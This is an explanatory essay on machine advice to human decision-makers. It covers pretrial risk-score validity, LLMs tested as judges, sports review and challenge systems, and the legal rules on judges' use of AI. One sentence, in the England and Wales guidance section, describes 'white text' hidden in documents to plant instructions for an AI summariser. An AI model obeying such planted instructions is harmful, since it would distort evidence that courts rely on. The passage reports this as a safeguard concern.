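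Flags are much less reliable when the outcome is rare. About 6 per cent of the defendants in the Dane County data had a new violent arrest. If a tool flagged 60 per cent of those people and 30 per cent of the others, only about one flagged person in nine would have a new violent arrest. The PSA's violence flag has also ranked people poorly in some places. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) cites an earlier study in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, that found an AUC of 0.57 for the flag. These weaknesses gave Multnomah County good reason to keep the flag from its judges.

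A tool can have a high AUC and still give wrong percentages. If someone halved every estimate, their order and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but the tool would predict half as many missed court dates. Calibration tests the percentages themselves, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report it.

The PSA's scores correspond to different percentages in different places. For people with the highest missed-court score, a 6, the Calaveras table gives a 65 per cent chance of appearing in court and the Boone County table gives 60 per cent. Severson and colleagues found that 48.5 per cent appeared in two New Mexico districts, where the study covered only felony cases. A judge who has learned what a 6 means in one county could be badly wrong in another. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais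 and Chen (2025) recommended limiting the role of the missed-court score in decisions about services.

### The outcomes nobody sees

The worked example covered only people whom judges had released. Suppose the judges also detained 200 others, 100 of whom the tool had flagged. The flag would be right for 220 of 460 people (48 per cent) if all 100 would have missed court, and for 120 of 460 (26 per cent) if none would have. No amount of data on released defendants can show where in that range the true figure lies. Most validation studies have this problem, known as selective labels. Severson and colleagues, for instance, had to leave out defendants who stayed in custody throughout their cases.

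Researchers could fill the gap by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. But a judge may have detained someone because of information the score does not include, such as a threat described in the police report. In Fulton County, Georgia, nearly 40 per cent of detained people had a missed-court score of 1 or 2, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. The judges may have known something important about those people, or they may have detained many of them needlessly.

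The same gap makes judges just as hard to evaluate, since a judge who detained everyone would have no failures on record. Random assignment, as in the Dane County trial, still allows a fair comparison between decisions made with and without a tool's advice.

Release conditions also make it harder to judge whether a risk score was accurate. Reminders can improve court appearance rates by 30 to 50 per cent, according to APPR's guide. If a high score leads to closer supervision and the person then attends court, the prediction looks wrong even if the person would have missed court without that help.

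### Models that predict the judge

Some researchers avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking whether a formula can predict the judge's ruling. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, they fitted small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and pending cases. For 17 magistrates, a small tree could reproduce at least 85 per cent of the rulings.

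The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused release on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, in 82.5 per cent of the cases. A formula that always predicted refusal would therefore do well overall. The figure also leaves out the cases that none of the best trees could explain, which made up 2 to 33 per cent of rulings, depending on the magistrate.

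The researchers read a sample of the hearing records for the excluded cases and traced every one to an error in the data, a charge from outside the county or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. A tool built on the same data would miss those details too. Magistrates were consistent with their own rulings on similar cases 76 per cent of the time, but agreed with each other only about 55 per cent of the time. A formula modelled on one magistrate would therefore reproduce that magistrate's habits, and the study does not show whose habits led to better outcomes.

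### Language models given a judge's case

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can read the briefs in a case and produce both a ruling and reasons for it. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested one in *Judge AI* (2025) by repeating an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had received one of four versions of a war-crimes appeal, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the precedent either supported or went against the lower court's decision.

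The judges' rulings depended heavily on which defendant they had, and the precedent had no detectable effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead followed the precedent and responded little to the defendant. Posner and Saran tried to prompt it to decide more like a judge, but did not succeed. They described the model as a formalist, meaning it applied legal rules without much regard for the circumstances.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a dispute over which state's law should govern a car accident. GPT-5 always reached the result that the experimenters had classed as legally correct, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 per cent of the time. The gap doesn't measure how often the judges were wrong, because some of them had to apply a flexible legal standard that leaves room for judgement. Each experiment used a single dispute with the issues already set out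 in briefs, so neither tested whether a model can find a missing fact or assess a witness's credibility. And because no judge saw a model's answer before ruling, the experiments cannot show how a machine-written draft affects a judge's decision.

### Systems in use and systems announced

For years, Chinese courts have used software to compare a judge's case with earlier ones. In a typical similar-case system, the software extracts the main facts and legal issues from the file, searches a database of judgments and shows the judge the closest matches. A deviation-warning system later compares the judge's proposed result, such as a prison sentence, with the results in similar cases and issues an alert if the difference is large. In some courts the alert also goes to the judge's superiors. The judge can still keep the original ruling, but may find that harder than ignoring a risk score if a superior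 has seen the alert. If many judges move towards the usual result, later searches will find fewer exceptions to it.

Drafting by language models is newer. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system that helps judges review files and drafts judgments for them to revise.

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside the courts, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence, and the system summarises each side's position so that the parties can check whether the summaries are accurate. It then assesses the claims and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and signs the award, which has no force without that signature.

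Like a bail tool's score, the draft is advisory, but it gives the human much more. A judge who receives two scores of 5 still has to decide what to order and explain why, while an arbitrator who receives a finished award can adopt both the result and the reasoning. The signature doesn't show how long the arbitrator spent reviewing the draft.

Some well-known systems never reached a courtroom. In 2019, news reports claimed that Estonia was building a "robot judge" to decide small claims. The country's justice ministry later denied having any such project.

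## Who can call for review in sport, and what it takes to change a call

In most sports, the machine or video is used after an official has made a call, so the rules must specify who can ask for a review, how often, and how wrong a call must be before it is changed.

| | Who decides first | Who can start a review | Limit | What changes the call | Whose ruling stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis with challenges | Line judge or chair umpire | Players | Usually three failed challenges a set, plus one in a tie-break | Any disagreement with the tracking | The machine's |
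| Tennis with live line calling | Machine | Nobody | – | – | The machine's |
| Baseball, balls and strikes | Plate umpire | Batter, pitcher or catcher | Two failed challenges a game, with more in extra innings | Any disagreement with the tracking | The machine's |
| Cricket, leg before wicket | On-field umpire | Batter or fielding captain | Three failed reviews an innings in Test matches | Tracking that is clear of a set margin | The machine's, except on marginal balls |
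| Football | Referee | Referee, often on the video assistant's advice | None | A clear and obvious error or a serious missed incident | The referee's |

### Who may ask

In tennis and baseball, the players involved request the review. In a tennis match with challenges, a player can challenge the call on a shot that ended the point, or stop playing during a point to challenge a call immediately. The challenge counts against the player's allowance only if it fails. Live line calling makes challenges unnecessary because the machine has already given the ruling that a challenge would produce. At the French Open, which still has line judges, a player can ask the chair umpire to inspect the mark in the clay.

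Under the rules that Major League Baseball announced for 2026, only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a ball or strike. They must do so immediately, without help from coaches or team-mates, who might have seen the pitch's location on a screen. Each team starts with two challenges, keeps any it wins, and gets one at the start of any extra inning it enters with none. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, a page of league statistics, nobody can challenge while a position player is filling in as pitcher.

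Under cricket's Decision Review System, the batter or the fielding captain can request a review by making a T sign with the arms within 15 seconds. A third umpire, who watches replays off the field, then checks the decision. Many reviews concern leg before wicket, in which a batter is out if the ball hits the body, usually the pad, and would otherwise have hit the stumps. The tracking system therefore has to predict the path the ball would have taken. The on-field umpires can also consult the third umpire themselves on other matters, such as run-outs.

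Football players and coaches have no right to a review under the standard video assistant system. The video assistant referee (VAR) checks incidents throughout the match and can recommend a review, but only the referee can start one. The referee has to make a call first and cannot leave a hard decision to the video.

When players have a limited number of challenges, they save them for calls that look wrong or matter a great deal, so reviews stay rare even without a demanding standard for overturning calls. Football has no limit, so it relies on a demanding standard to keep reviews rare, while cricket uses both.

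### How wrong a call has to be

In tennis and baseball challenges, the machine's ruling stands regardless of the initial call. If baseball's ABS finds that a pitch even barely touched the zone, a called ball becomes a strike. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said in KSL's report on the season that umpires do not like losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the league developed the system, cites league officials' figure of 0.17 inches for the system's median error, so the umpire may have been right on a call that close.

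Cricket gives the initial call some weight. If the tracking system predicts that the ball would have hit the stumps with less than half its width, the screen shows "umpire's call" and the on-field decision stands. A similar margin applies to where the ball struck the batter. The side that asked for the review doesn't lose it in these cases.

Under "umpire's call", two identical balls, each projected to clip the leg stump with 40 per cent of its width, can lead to opposite decisions that both survive review, because one umpire gave the batter out and another did not. Critics find this absurd, but giving the batter out for any predicted contact would treat a projected graze as a certainty, and always giving the batter not out would favour the batting side on every doubtful ball. Which of the three rules is best depends on whether umpires judge marginal balls better than chance. If they do,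 the initial call adds evidence that the tracking system lacks. If they don't, "umpire's call" makes the result depend on which umpire is officiating.

Baseball also has an older video review, for questions such as whether a runner reached base in time. Officials overturn these calls only on "clear and convincing evidence". Of 1,294 team challenges in 2026, according to KSL, officials overturned 52.9 per cent, confirmed 18.8 per cent as correct, and let 28.4 per cent (367 calls) stand because the video did not settle them. Officials would have overturned some of those 367 if they had only needed to think the initial call was probably wrong.

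Football's standard protects judgements about matters that no camera can measure. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* of the International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of the game, allows the video assistant to intervene only for a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident" concerning one of a short list of matters, such as a goal, a penalty or a red card. If a defender's leg brushes an attacker, who falls in the penalty area, some experienced referees would give a penalty and others would not. Either decision should stand, because neither is clearly wrong.

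Software can apply cricket's margin, but a person has to judge whether an error meets football's "clear and obvious" standard. After a disputed penalty, people therefore argue about whether there was a foul and also about whether the mistake was plain enough for the video assistant to step in. Two video assistants can agree that a referee was wrong but disagree about whether the error was clear, so similar incidents can end differently. The standard matters much less for offside, because officials treat a player's position as a fact and can disallow a goal over a few centimetres.

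For 2026, IFAB lengthened the list of reviewable incidents. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* allows the video assistant to help when a player is sent off after a clearly incorrect second yellow card, or when the referee shows a card for an offence that a player on the other team committed. Competitions can also choose to allow reviews of corner kicks that the referee clearly should not have given, if the correction does not delay the restart. IFAB's *Circular 34* (2026) sets 1 July as the start date for the year's law changes and announces a trial of one more reviewable category. Newsday reported that the new review powers would also apply at the men's World Cup, although it began in June.

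Under the change to second yellow cards, the video assistant can have a wrong one cancelled but cannot ask for one that the referee failed to show, according to Foot Africa's *UEFA issues new guidelines for VAR use*. Opponents therefore have no remedy when a player who deserved a second yellow stays on.

While the list of incidents grew, European football's governing body, UEFA, was trying to limit the use of video. UEFA and refereeing officials from its 55 national associations agreed on common guidelines for the 2026–27 season, according to beIN SPORTS's *UEFA Tightens VAR Guidelines to Reduce Match Interruptions*. MyJoyOnline reported that the officials complained of "lengthy, microscopic reviews" and wanted the video assistant to intervene only when a decision was "blatantly incorrect" or the referee had missed a clear incident. That wording signals a stricter attitude, but "blatantly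 incorrect" is no easier to measure than "clear and obvious".

Foot Africa reports that FIFA, unlike UEFA, favoured more frequent use of video at the World Cup. A longer list of reviewable incidents produces more reviews even when officials apply the same standard to each, so more reviews would not by themselves show that officials had lowered it.

### When a challenge is worth the risk

A player with a limited number of challenges has to weigh the present call against later ones. Let *p* be the chance that the challenge succeeds, *G* the gain if it does, and *V* the value of the challenge that the team loses if it fails. On average, challenging is worth

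*pG* − (1 − *p*)*V*

which is above zero when

*p* > *V* / (*G* + *V*).

If overturning the call would gain the team 0.5 runs and a failed challenge would lose it 0.1 runs, the player should challenge whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 per cent. So a player can be right to challenge a call that the umpire probably got right. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players much the same advice: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

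In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) use the same rule but estimate each part from baseball data. They base the gain on how many runs teams went on to score in each of 288 combinations of runners, outs and count in 2023–2025. Two first-inning calls from 2026, both with two outs and two challenges left, show how much the gain varies. Starling Marte of Kansas City did not challenge a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Nathaniel Lowe of Cincinnati successfully challenged the first pitch he saw, with nobody on base.

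| Situation | Gain from an overturn (runs) | Cost of a failed challenge (runs) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marte's third strike | 0.782 | 0.090 | 10.3% |
| Lowe's first pitch | 0.032 | 0.085 | 72.6% |
| Home batter, first inning, no outs, two challenges left | 0.100 | about 0.09 | 47% |
| The same, one challenge left | 0.100 | about 0.16 | 61% |

The cost of a failed challenge also varies. If *C*(*k*) is the number of runs that a team with *k* challenges can expect to recover from later calls, losing one costs

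*V* = *C*(*k*) − *C*(*k* − 1).

The researchers found *C*(*k*) by estimating from records of earlier games which calls a team was still likely to face, and assuming that the team would use its remaining challenges as well as possible. A team's last challenge is worth more than the first of two, as the bottom rows of the table show. Both lose value as the game goes on, so a player can challenge with less certainty in the ninth inning than in the first.

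The remaining refinement concerns *p*. The player has only an impression of where the ball went, which the researchers treat as the true distance from the edge of the zone plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for the fielding side. They combine this impression with how often umpires' calls in the same count are wrong. Marte's pitch missed the zone by 2.43 inches. Even a batter who had exactly that impression should give an overturn only a 39 per cent chance, because his eyesight is imprecise and most called strikes really are strikes. That is still far above the 10.3 per cent Marte needed, so he should have challenged. Lowe probably should not have, even though he won, because the gain was too small to justify the risk unless he was very confident.

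The researchers developed their policy on games from the first half of the season and tested it on 983 later ones. It recovered an estimated 0.536 runs a game across both teams, compared with 0.452 for the players' own decisions. It used more challenges (6.1 a game instead of 4.6), and fewer of them succeeded (44 per cent instead of 55). Players seem to have been too cautious about challenging, especially when batting, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

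That improvement is probably an upper estimate of what a team could gain in practice. A player has about a second to decide and would have to know a threshold that changes with the count, runners, inning and number of challenges left. The test also leaves the rest of each game unchanged, although a changed call would have altered the pitches that followed. It counts runs rather than wins, so it treats a run in a 9–1 game like a run in a tied one. Tennis players may have less room to improve. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Abramitzky and colleagues that found players' challenges close to the best strategy under its model.

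### Baseball's first season of challenges

Over the 2026 regular season, players won 5,686 of their 10,557 challenges, or 54 per cent. KSL's figures differ by who asked and when.

| Challenges | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By catchers | 59% |
| By batters | 49% |
| By pitchers | 40% |
| In the first three innings | 61% |
| In the ninth inning | 40% |

Success falls over the course of a game, as we would expect from the threshold. In the ninth inning an unused challenge will soon be worthless, so players challenge calls they would have let go earlier. They made 1,366 challenges in that inning, more than in any other, even though many games end without the second half of it. High stakes have a similar effect. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, with figures to mid-June, gives a success rate of 59 per cent on the first pitch to a batter and 38 per cent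 on a full count, when the call decides the batter's turn.

Catchers might succeed more often than batters because they see the pitch better or because they challenge only the safest cases. Caution alone would make them challenge less often, but in Lee and colleagues' 2026 data, the fielding side challenged 31 to 65 per cent of calls that were wrong by one to three inches, while the batting side challenged 19 to 30 per cent. This fits the explanation that catchers see the pitch better, though there could be other reasons, such as a difference in what the two sides stood to gain.

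A catcher's success rate is a poor guide to the value of his challenges. Realmuto won 81 per cent of his, the best rate among catchers who made at least 75, yet he is not among the six catchers whom KSL lists as preventing the most runs. Three of those six, Francisco Alvarez, Freddy Fermin and Drew Romo, had the lowest success rates of all, at 47 or 48 per cent. The run totals are an imperfect measure, since they appear to count only the calls that each catcher won and so overstate the value of players who challenged freely and lost often.

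Challenges had a small effect on each team. Cincinnati gained the most, a net 16.8 runs, or about a tenth of a run per game over 162 games. Cleveland lost the most, a net 13.4 runs.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Among umpires who faced more than 100 challenges, Andy Fletcher had the highest overturn rate, with 80 of 121 challenged calls reversed, or 66 per cent. Jansen Visconti had the lowest, at 42 per cent. These rates cover only challenged calls, so they don't show that Fletcher got two-thirds of all his calls wrong or that he was a worse umpire than Visconti.

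An overturn rate covers only the calls that players chose to dispute. Players disputed about 3 per cent of called pitches in the 983 games that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues used for their test. Umpire Scorecards, an independent website that rates every umpire, put individual umpires' accuracy for 2025 between 91 and 96 per cent, according to Wang and colleagues. An umpire's overturn rate and accuracy rating can give very different pictures of performance.

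| | Umpire A | Umpire B |
|---|---|---|
| Called pitches | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong calls | 12 | 6 |
| Challenges | 5 | 4 |
| Overturned calls | 2 | 3 |
| Error rate | 8% | 4% |
| Overturn rate | 40% | 75% |

Umpire A made twice as many mistakes but has a much lower overturn rate, because players missed most of the mistakes and wasted challenges on correct calls. Something similar happens in real games, where players let many wrong calls stand even when they have challenges left.

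The overturn rate also depends on when players challenge. An umpire who happens to face more challenges in the ninth inning or with the bases loaded will have a larger share of calls upheld, because players challenge in those situations even when they are less likely to succeed. Luck also affects the rate. An umpire with 110 challenges and a true overturn rate of 54 per cent would finish between about 45 and 63 per cent in 19 seasons out of 20. The machine can also reverse a call that was right under the written rule, because its strike zone differs from the rulebook's.

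For the same reason, the success rate of challenges can't show that umpires are accurate. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) took a success rate of about 50 per cent in the minor leagues as fairly flattering to umpires, since players who felt wronged were mistaken half the time. But a player who challenges with a 17 per cent chance of success doesn't necessarily feel wronged, and many wronged players never challenged. Measuring an umpire's error rate requires comparing every call with the tracking data, including the calls that nobody disputed.

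### Challenges or full automation

Tennis began with challenges, but most top events have since replaced them with a machine that calls every ball. Baseball tested both systems in the minor leagues and chose challenges, which the people involved clearly preferred. Wang and colleagues, citing documents that MLB gave them, report that support in a 2024 league survey divided as follows.

| Preferred arrangement | Players and coaches | Fans |
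|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 54% | 47% |
| Umpires alone | 38% | 30% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 8% | 23% |

In another survey the league published, from the 2025 spring games, 69 per cent of fans chose challenges and 31 per cent chose human umpires. It does not help answer this question because it had no option for full automation.

One reason for the preference is a skill called framing. A catcher can make a pitch just outside the zone look like a strike by moving the glove slightly and smoothly while receiving it. Full automation would make that skill worthless, but under the challenge system it still works on every pitch that nobody challenges. But framing a pitch outside the zone succeeds only when the umpire gets the call wrong, so fans who want to keep it are asking for some mistakes to stand. A sport can reasonably make that choice for the sake of the game, though a court could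 not do the same with its own errors.

The challenge system also adds a skill, because players have to judge when to challenge. Each challenge added only about 14 seconds in the 2025 spring games. Rob Manfred, the commissioner, defended the format as a way to correct missed calls in important situations while keeping the umpire's role. In those spring games, players did challenge more often when more was at stake, disputing 6.9 per cent of called pitches on a full count and 1.9 per cent of first pitches.

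However, the system leaves most of the harm from wrong calls uncorrected. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that a player who always knew the exact location of the pitch would have recovered 1.347 runs a game across both teams. Real players recovered 0.452, about a third of that. Better strategy would not close the gap, because even the researchers' own policy recovers only 40 per cent. Most of the shortfall occurs because people cannot see exactly where a fast pitch crossed the plate, which is also why umpires make the mistakes.

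The correction is also uneven. By the same estimates, the fielding side recovered about 42 per cent of the runs available to it and the batting side about 26 per cent, so the format slightly favours the team with the better view. A team that has lost both challenges cannot contest a later call, however obvious the mistake. The team chose to use its challenges, so this limit is fair to a coach planning a game. It is less fair to a batter who is wrongly called out in the eighth inning and cannot challenge because a team-mate guessed badly in the second.

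Full automation would also give players more information. In Korea, the machine rules on every pitch, and Lee and colleagues describe dugouts using hand signals and numbered grids to tell players where pitches landed in the zone. Under a challenge system, players learn the machine's ruling only on the few disputed pitches, which makes its zone harder to learn.

Umpires seem divided over full automation, though nobody has published a count of their views. League executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer it because they would no longer face scrutiny over every call. An early game in March 2026 showed that scrutiny, when Eugenio Suárez of Cincinnati successfully challenged two third strikes from the umpire C.B. Bucknor on consecutive pitches. A Reds broadcaster said the challenges drew the loudest cheers of the game, according to Defector. Defector's writer enjoyed the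 spectacle but asked why the sport doesn't let the machine call every pitch, if people agree that it can and should correct these mistakes.

That argument was persuasive in tennis, because a line judge's call involves no skill like framing that players want to keep, and the machine can call a ball out almost at once. Baseball's automated system was slower on some difficult pitches in the minor-league trials. When the league first tested it in 2019, using the rulebook's three-dimensional strike zone, players also complained about strikes on dropping curveballs that umpires would normally have called balls. The league adopted its flat zone largely to match what umpires already called. Engineers may be able to remove the delays, but the attachment to framing and to a human umpire would remain even with better tracking.

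## What the law requires of a judge who uses machine advice

A sports league can give a machine final authority by changing its rules, but courts have mostly refused to give machines that authority. The main laws and guidance on machine advice leave the ruling with the judge, but they differ on how the judge may use the advice and whether anyone can check that use afterwards.

### State v. Loomis

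Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the three remaining charges, but the plea deal let the judge take them into account.

Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis that included his COMPAS scores, which were high for all three risks the tool measured. The report warned that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences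 came to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He said that he could not check their accuracy because the formula was secret, that they described a group of people rather than him, and that they took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

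On accuracy, the court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, such as how many times police had arrested him (12), and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. But a defence expert had testified that the judge did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court accepted that the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals, and told judges to use their discretion in each case. Wisconsin's corrections department already expected its staff to disagree with the tool about 10 per cent of the time. The court also held that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. It did not decide whether the tool's use of sex violated equal protection, the constitutional rule against discrimination, because Loomis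 had not made that claim.

Wisconsin judges may use a COMPAS score to help decide whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as the score is not the "determinative factor". They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together, because a judge who decides that an offender is too dangerous to supervise in the community has usually decided on prison.

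The court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and give five warnings:

- The tool's owner has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on data about groups.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs constant monitoring.
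- The developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. The distinction is clear when the other evidence points firmly one way. In a close case, however, a judge who takes the score seriously can give a different sentence because of it.

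### Whether a warning changes what a judge does

The Loomis case gives some reason to doubt the value of warnings. The report contained an instruction not to use the scores to decide on imprisonment, and the judge mentioned them while ruling out probation. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight", mainly because he said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without them. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record. But people are poor at judging what influenced them, and this judge was defending a sentence he had already passed.

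The warnings also give a judge little to act on. A judge who learns that some studies have found racial disparities still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should be a 6 or stay an 8. The court said the warnings would help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but cited no test of that claim. Courts could run a simple test by attaching the warnings to a random half of reports and checking whether sentences followed the scores less closely in that half.

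*Algorithmic Injustice*, a critique in a University of North Carolina law journal, argues that the decision failed to protect due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case, which would give an appeal court a record to check. She also reported that when the justices asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked, "few answers were available". The company that made COMPAS had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused.

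### What the EU's AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Most of the duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, many of which it lists in Annex III. The entry for courts covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in out-of-court dispute resolution, so it would apply to an AI arbitrator like the American Arbitration Association's if one operated in the EU. A separate entry covers tools that help law-enforcement bodies assess whether someone will offend or reoffend.

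Article 6 exempts some systems on the list if they do not materially influence a decision. A system may qualify if, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, or does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The Act's preamble treats anonymising judgments and handling messages between court staff as administrative tasks outside the high-risk category. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, so a listed tool that predicts reoffending from someone's personal history would remain high-risk.

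Summaries are harder to classify because a program that reduces a 600-page file to two pages seems to do preparatory work but can also affect the ruling. If it omits the only witness who supports the defendant, the judge may rule without knowing the witness exists. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on how to classify systems under Article 6, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

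Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under a related article, the court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions concern what a judge is able to do, so a court could train its judges, give them a working override button and still find that they adopted every draft.

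Article 14 does not require a judge to explain a decision to override or agree with the system, but Article 86 entitles a person affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the system's role, whether or not the judge agreed with the system.

The high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For systems listed in Annex III, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

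### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation could get round such rules by having a person approve each result without examining it, as Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, warned in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021).

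The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely a person is to make future payments and passes it to banks, which decide whether to lend. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

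The parties disputed whether a score counts as a decision when someone else acts on it. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refused loan was serious enough, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. If a score were not a decision, SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The prohibition has exceptions, and the court sent the case back to a German court to decide whether one applied.

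The judgment concerned loans, and Article 22 does not cover criminal prosecutions, for which a separate EU directive has similar restrictions. But if courts applied the same reasoning to judges, a ruling would not count as human just because a judge had formal final authority. EU law does not apply in Dane County, but the judge there rejected the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of hearings, so under this reasoning the recommendation would probably not count as the decision. An arbitrator who signed 99 of every 100 machine-written awards unchanged would find it harder to argue that the decisions were human.

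Even 99 per cent agreement with the drafts would not by itself prove that the arbitrator had relied strongly on them, and few courts can compare rulings made with a draft to rulings made without one. As a more practical approach, the EDPS recommends that organisations presume a system is deciding automatically where people rely heavily on its recommendations, and arrange their oversight accordingly. It does not present this as an interpretation of the law.

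### Rules written for judges

China's courts use AI more widely than most. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allow judges to use a system's output only as reference material and hold them responsible for the decision. Judges may also stop using the system at any time. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government notes that training is not mandatory and that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings. In 2025, the maritime court in Xiamen required lawyers to fully disclose their use of AI, but the 2022 opinions do not require judges to disclose theirs in their judgments.

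A judge who follows these rules may still depend on what the software selects. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer, thinks judges should review the details of a case themselves and not rely on AI summaries, according to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

Colombia's rules came from a dispute over an autistic boy's health care. His mother wanted relief from insurance co-payments and help with transport to his therapy. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about children's right to health care and included the questions and answers in his reasons, according to a bulletin from Mi Manizales del Alma (2024). Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) concluded in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) that he had not violated due process, because he had already reached and justified his decision when he consulted ChatGPT.

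That reasoning resembles Loomis, where the court also approved the use of a machine partly because the machine had not determined the result. The Colombian judge printed the questions and answers, which at least let readers compare them with his own reasons. The Constitutional Court said that judges who use such tools must check the output, disclose the use and make clear where the results appear. It also ordered the country's judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to circulate the judgment to every court, and the council produced a plain-language guide, *ABC Sentencia IA T-323/24* (2024).

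In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. Judges do not generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment, so they can use AI without telling the parties. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance accepts AI for summarising long texts and administrative work but warns against using it for legal research or analysis. It also warns about "white text", words in a document that software can read but a person cannot see. A party could use white text to insert instructions for the AI system that summarises its evidence.

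US federal courts have had interim guidance on AI since July 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee after two judges had withdrawn error-filled orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The guidance allows AI but cautions against delegating decisions to it. It recommends that users verify all output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. Individual courts can write their own policies, so practice varies. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, said "There are no standards right now" in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, but the article is undated and may predate the guidance.

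UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts worldwide set out 15 principles, including transparency, auditability and human oversight, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. In a 2023 survey cited by UNESCO (2024), 44 per cent of judges and other court professionals used AI tools for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training.

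| Rules | What the judge must do | What the judge must disclose or record | Is a special reason needed to reject the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (Loomis) | Base the sentence on independent factors | Those factors | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the power to reverse it | An affected person can ask for an explanation | No |
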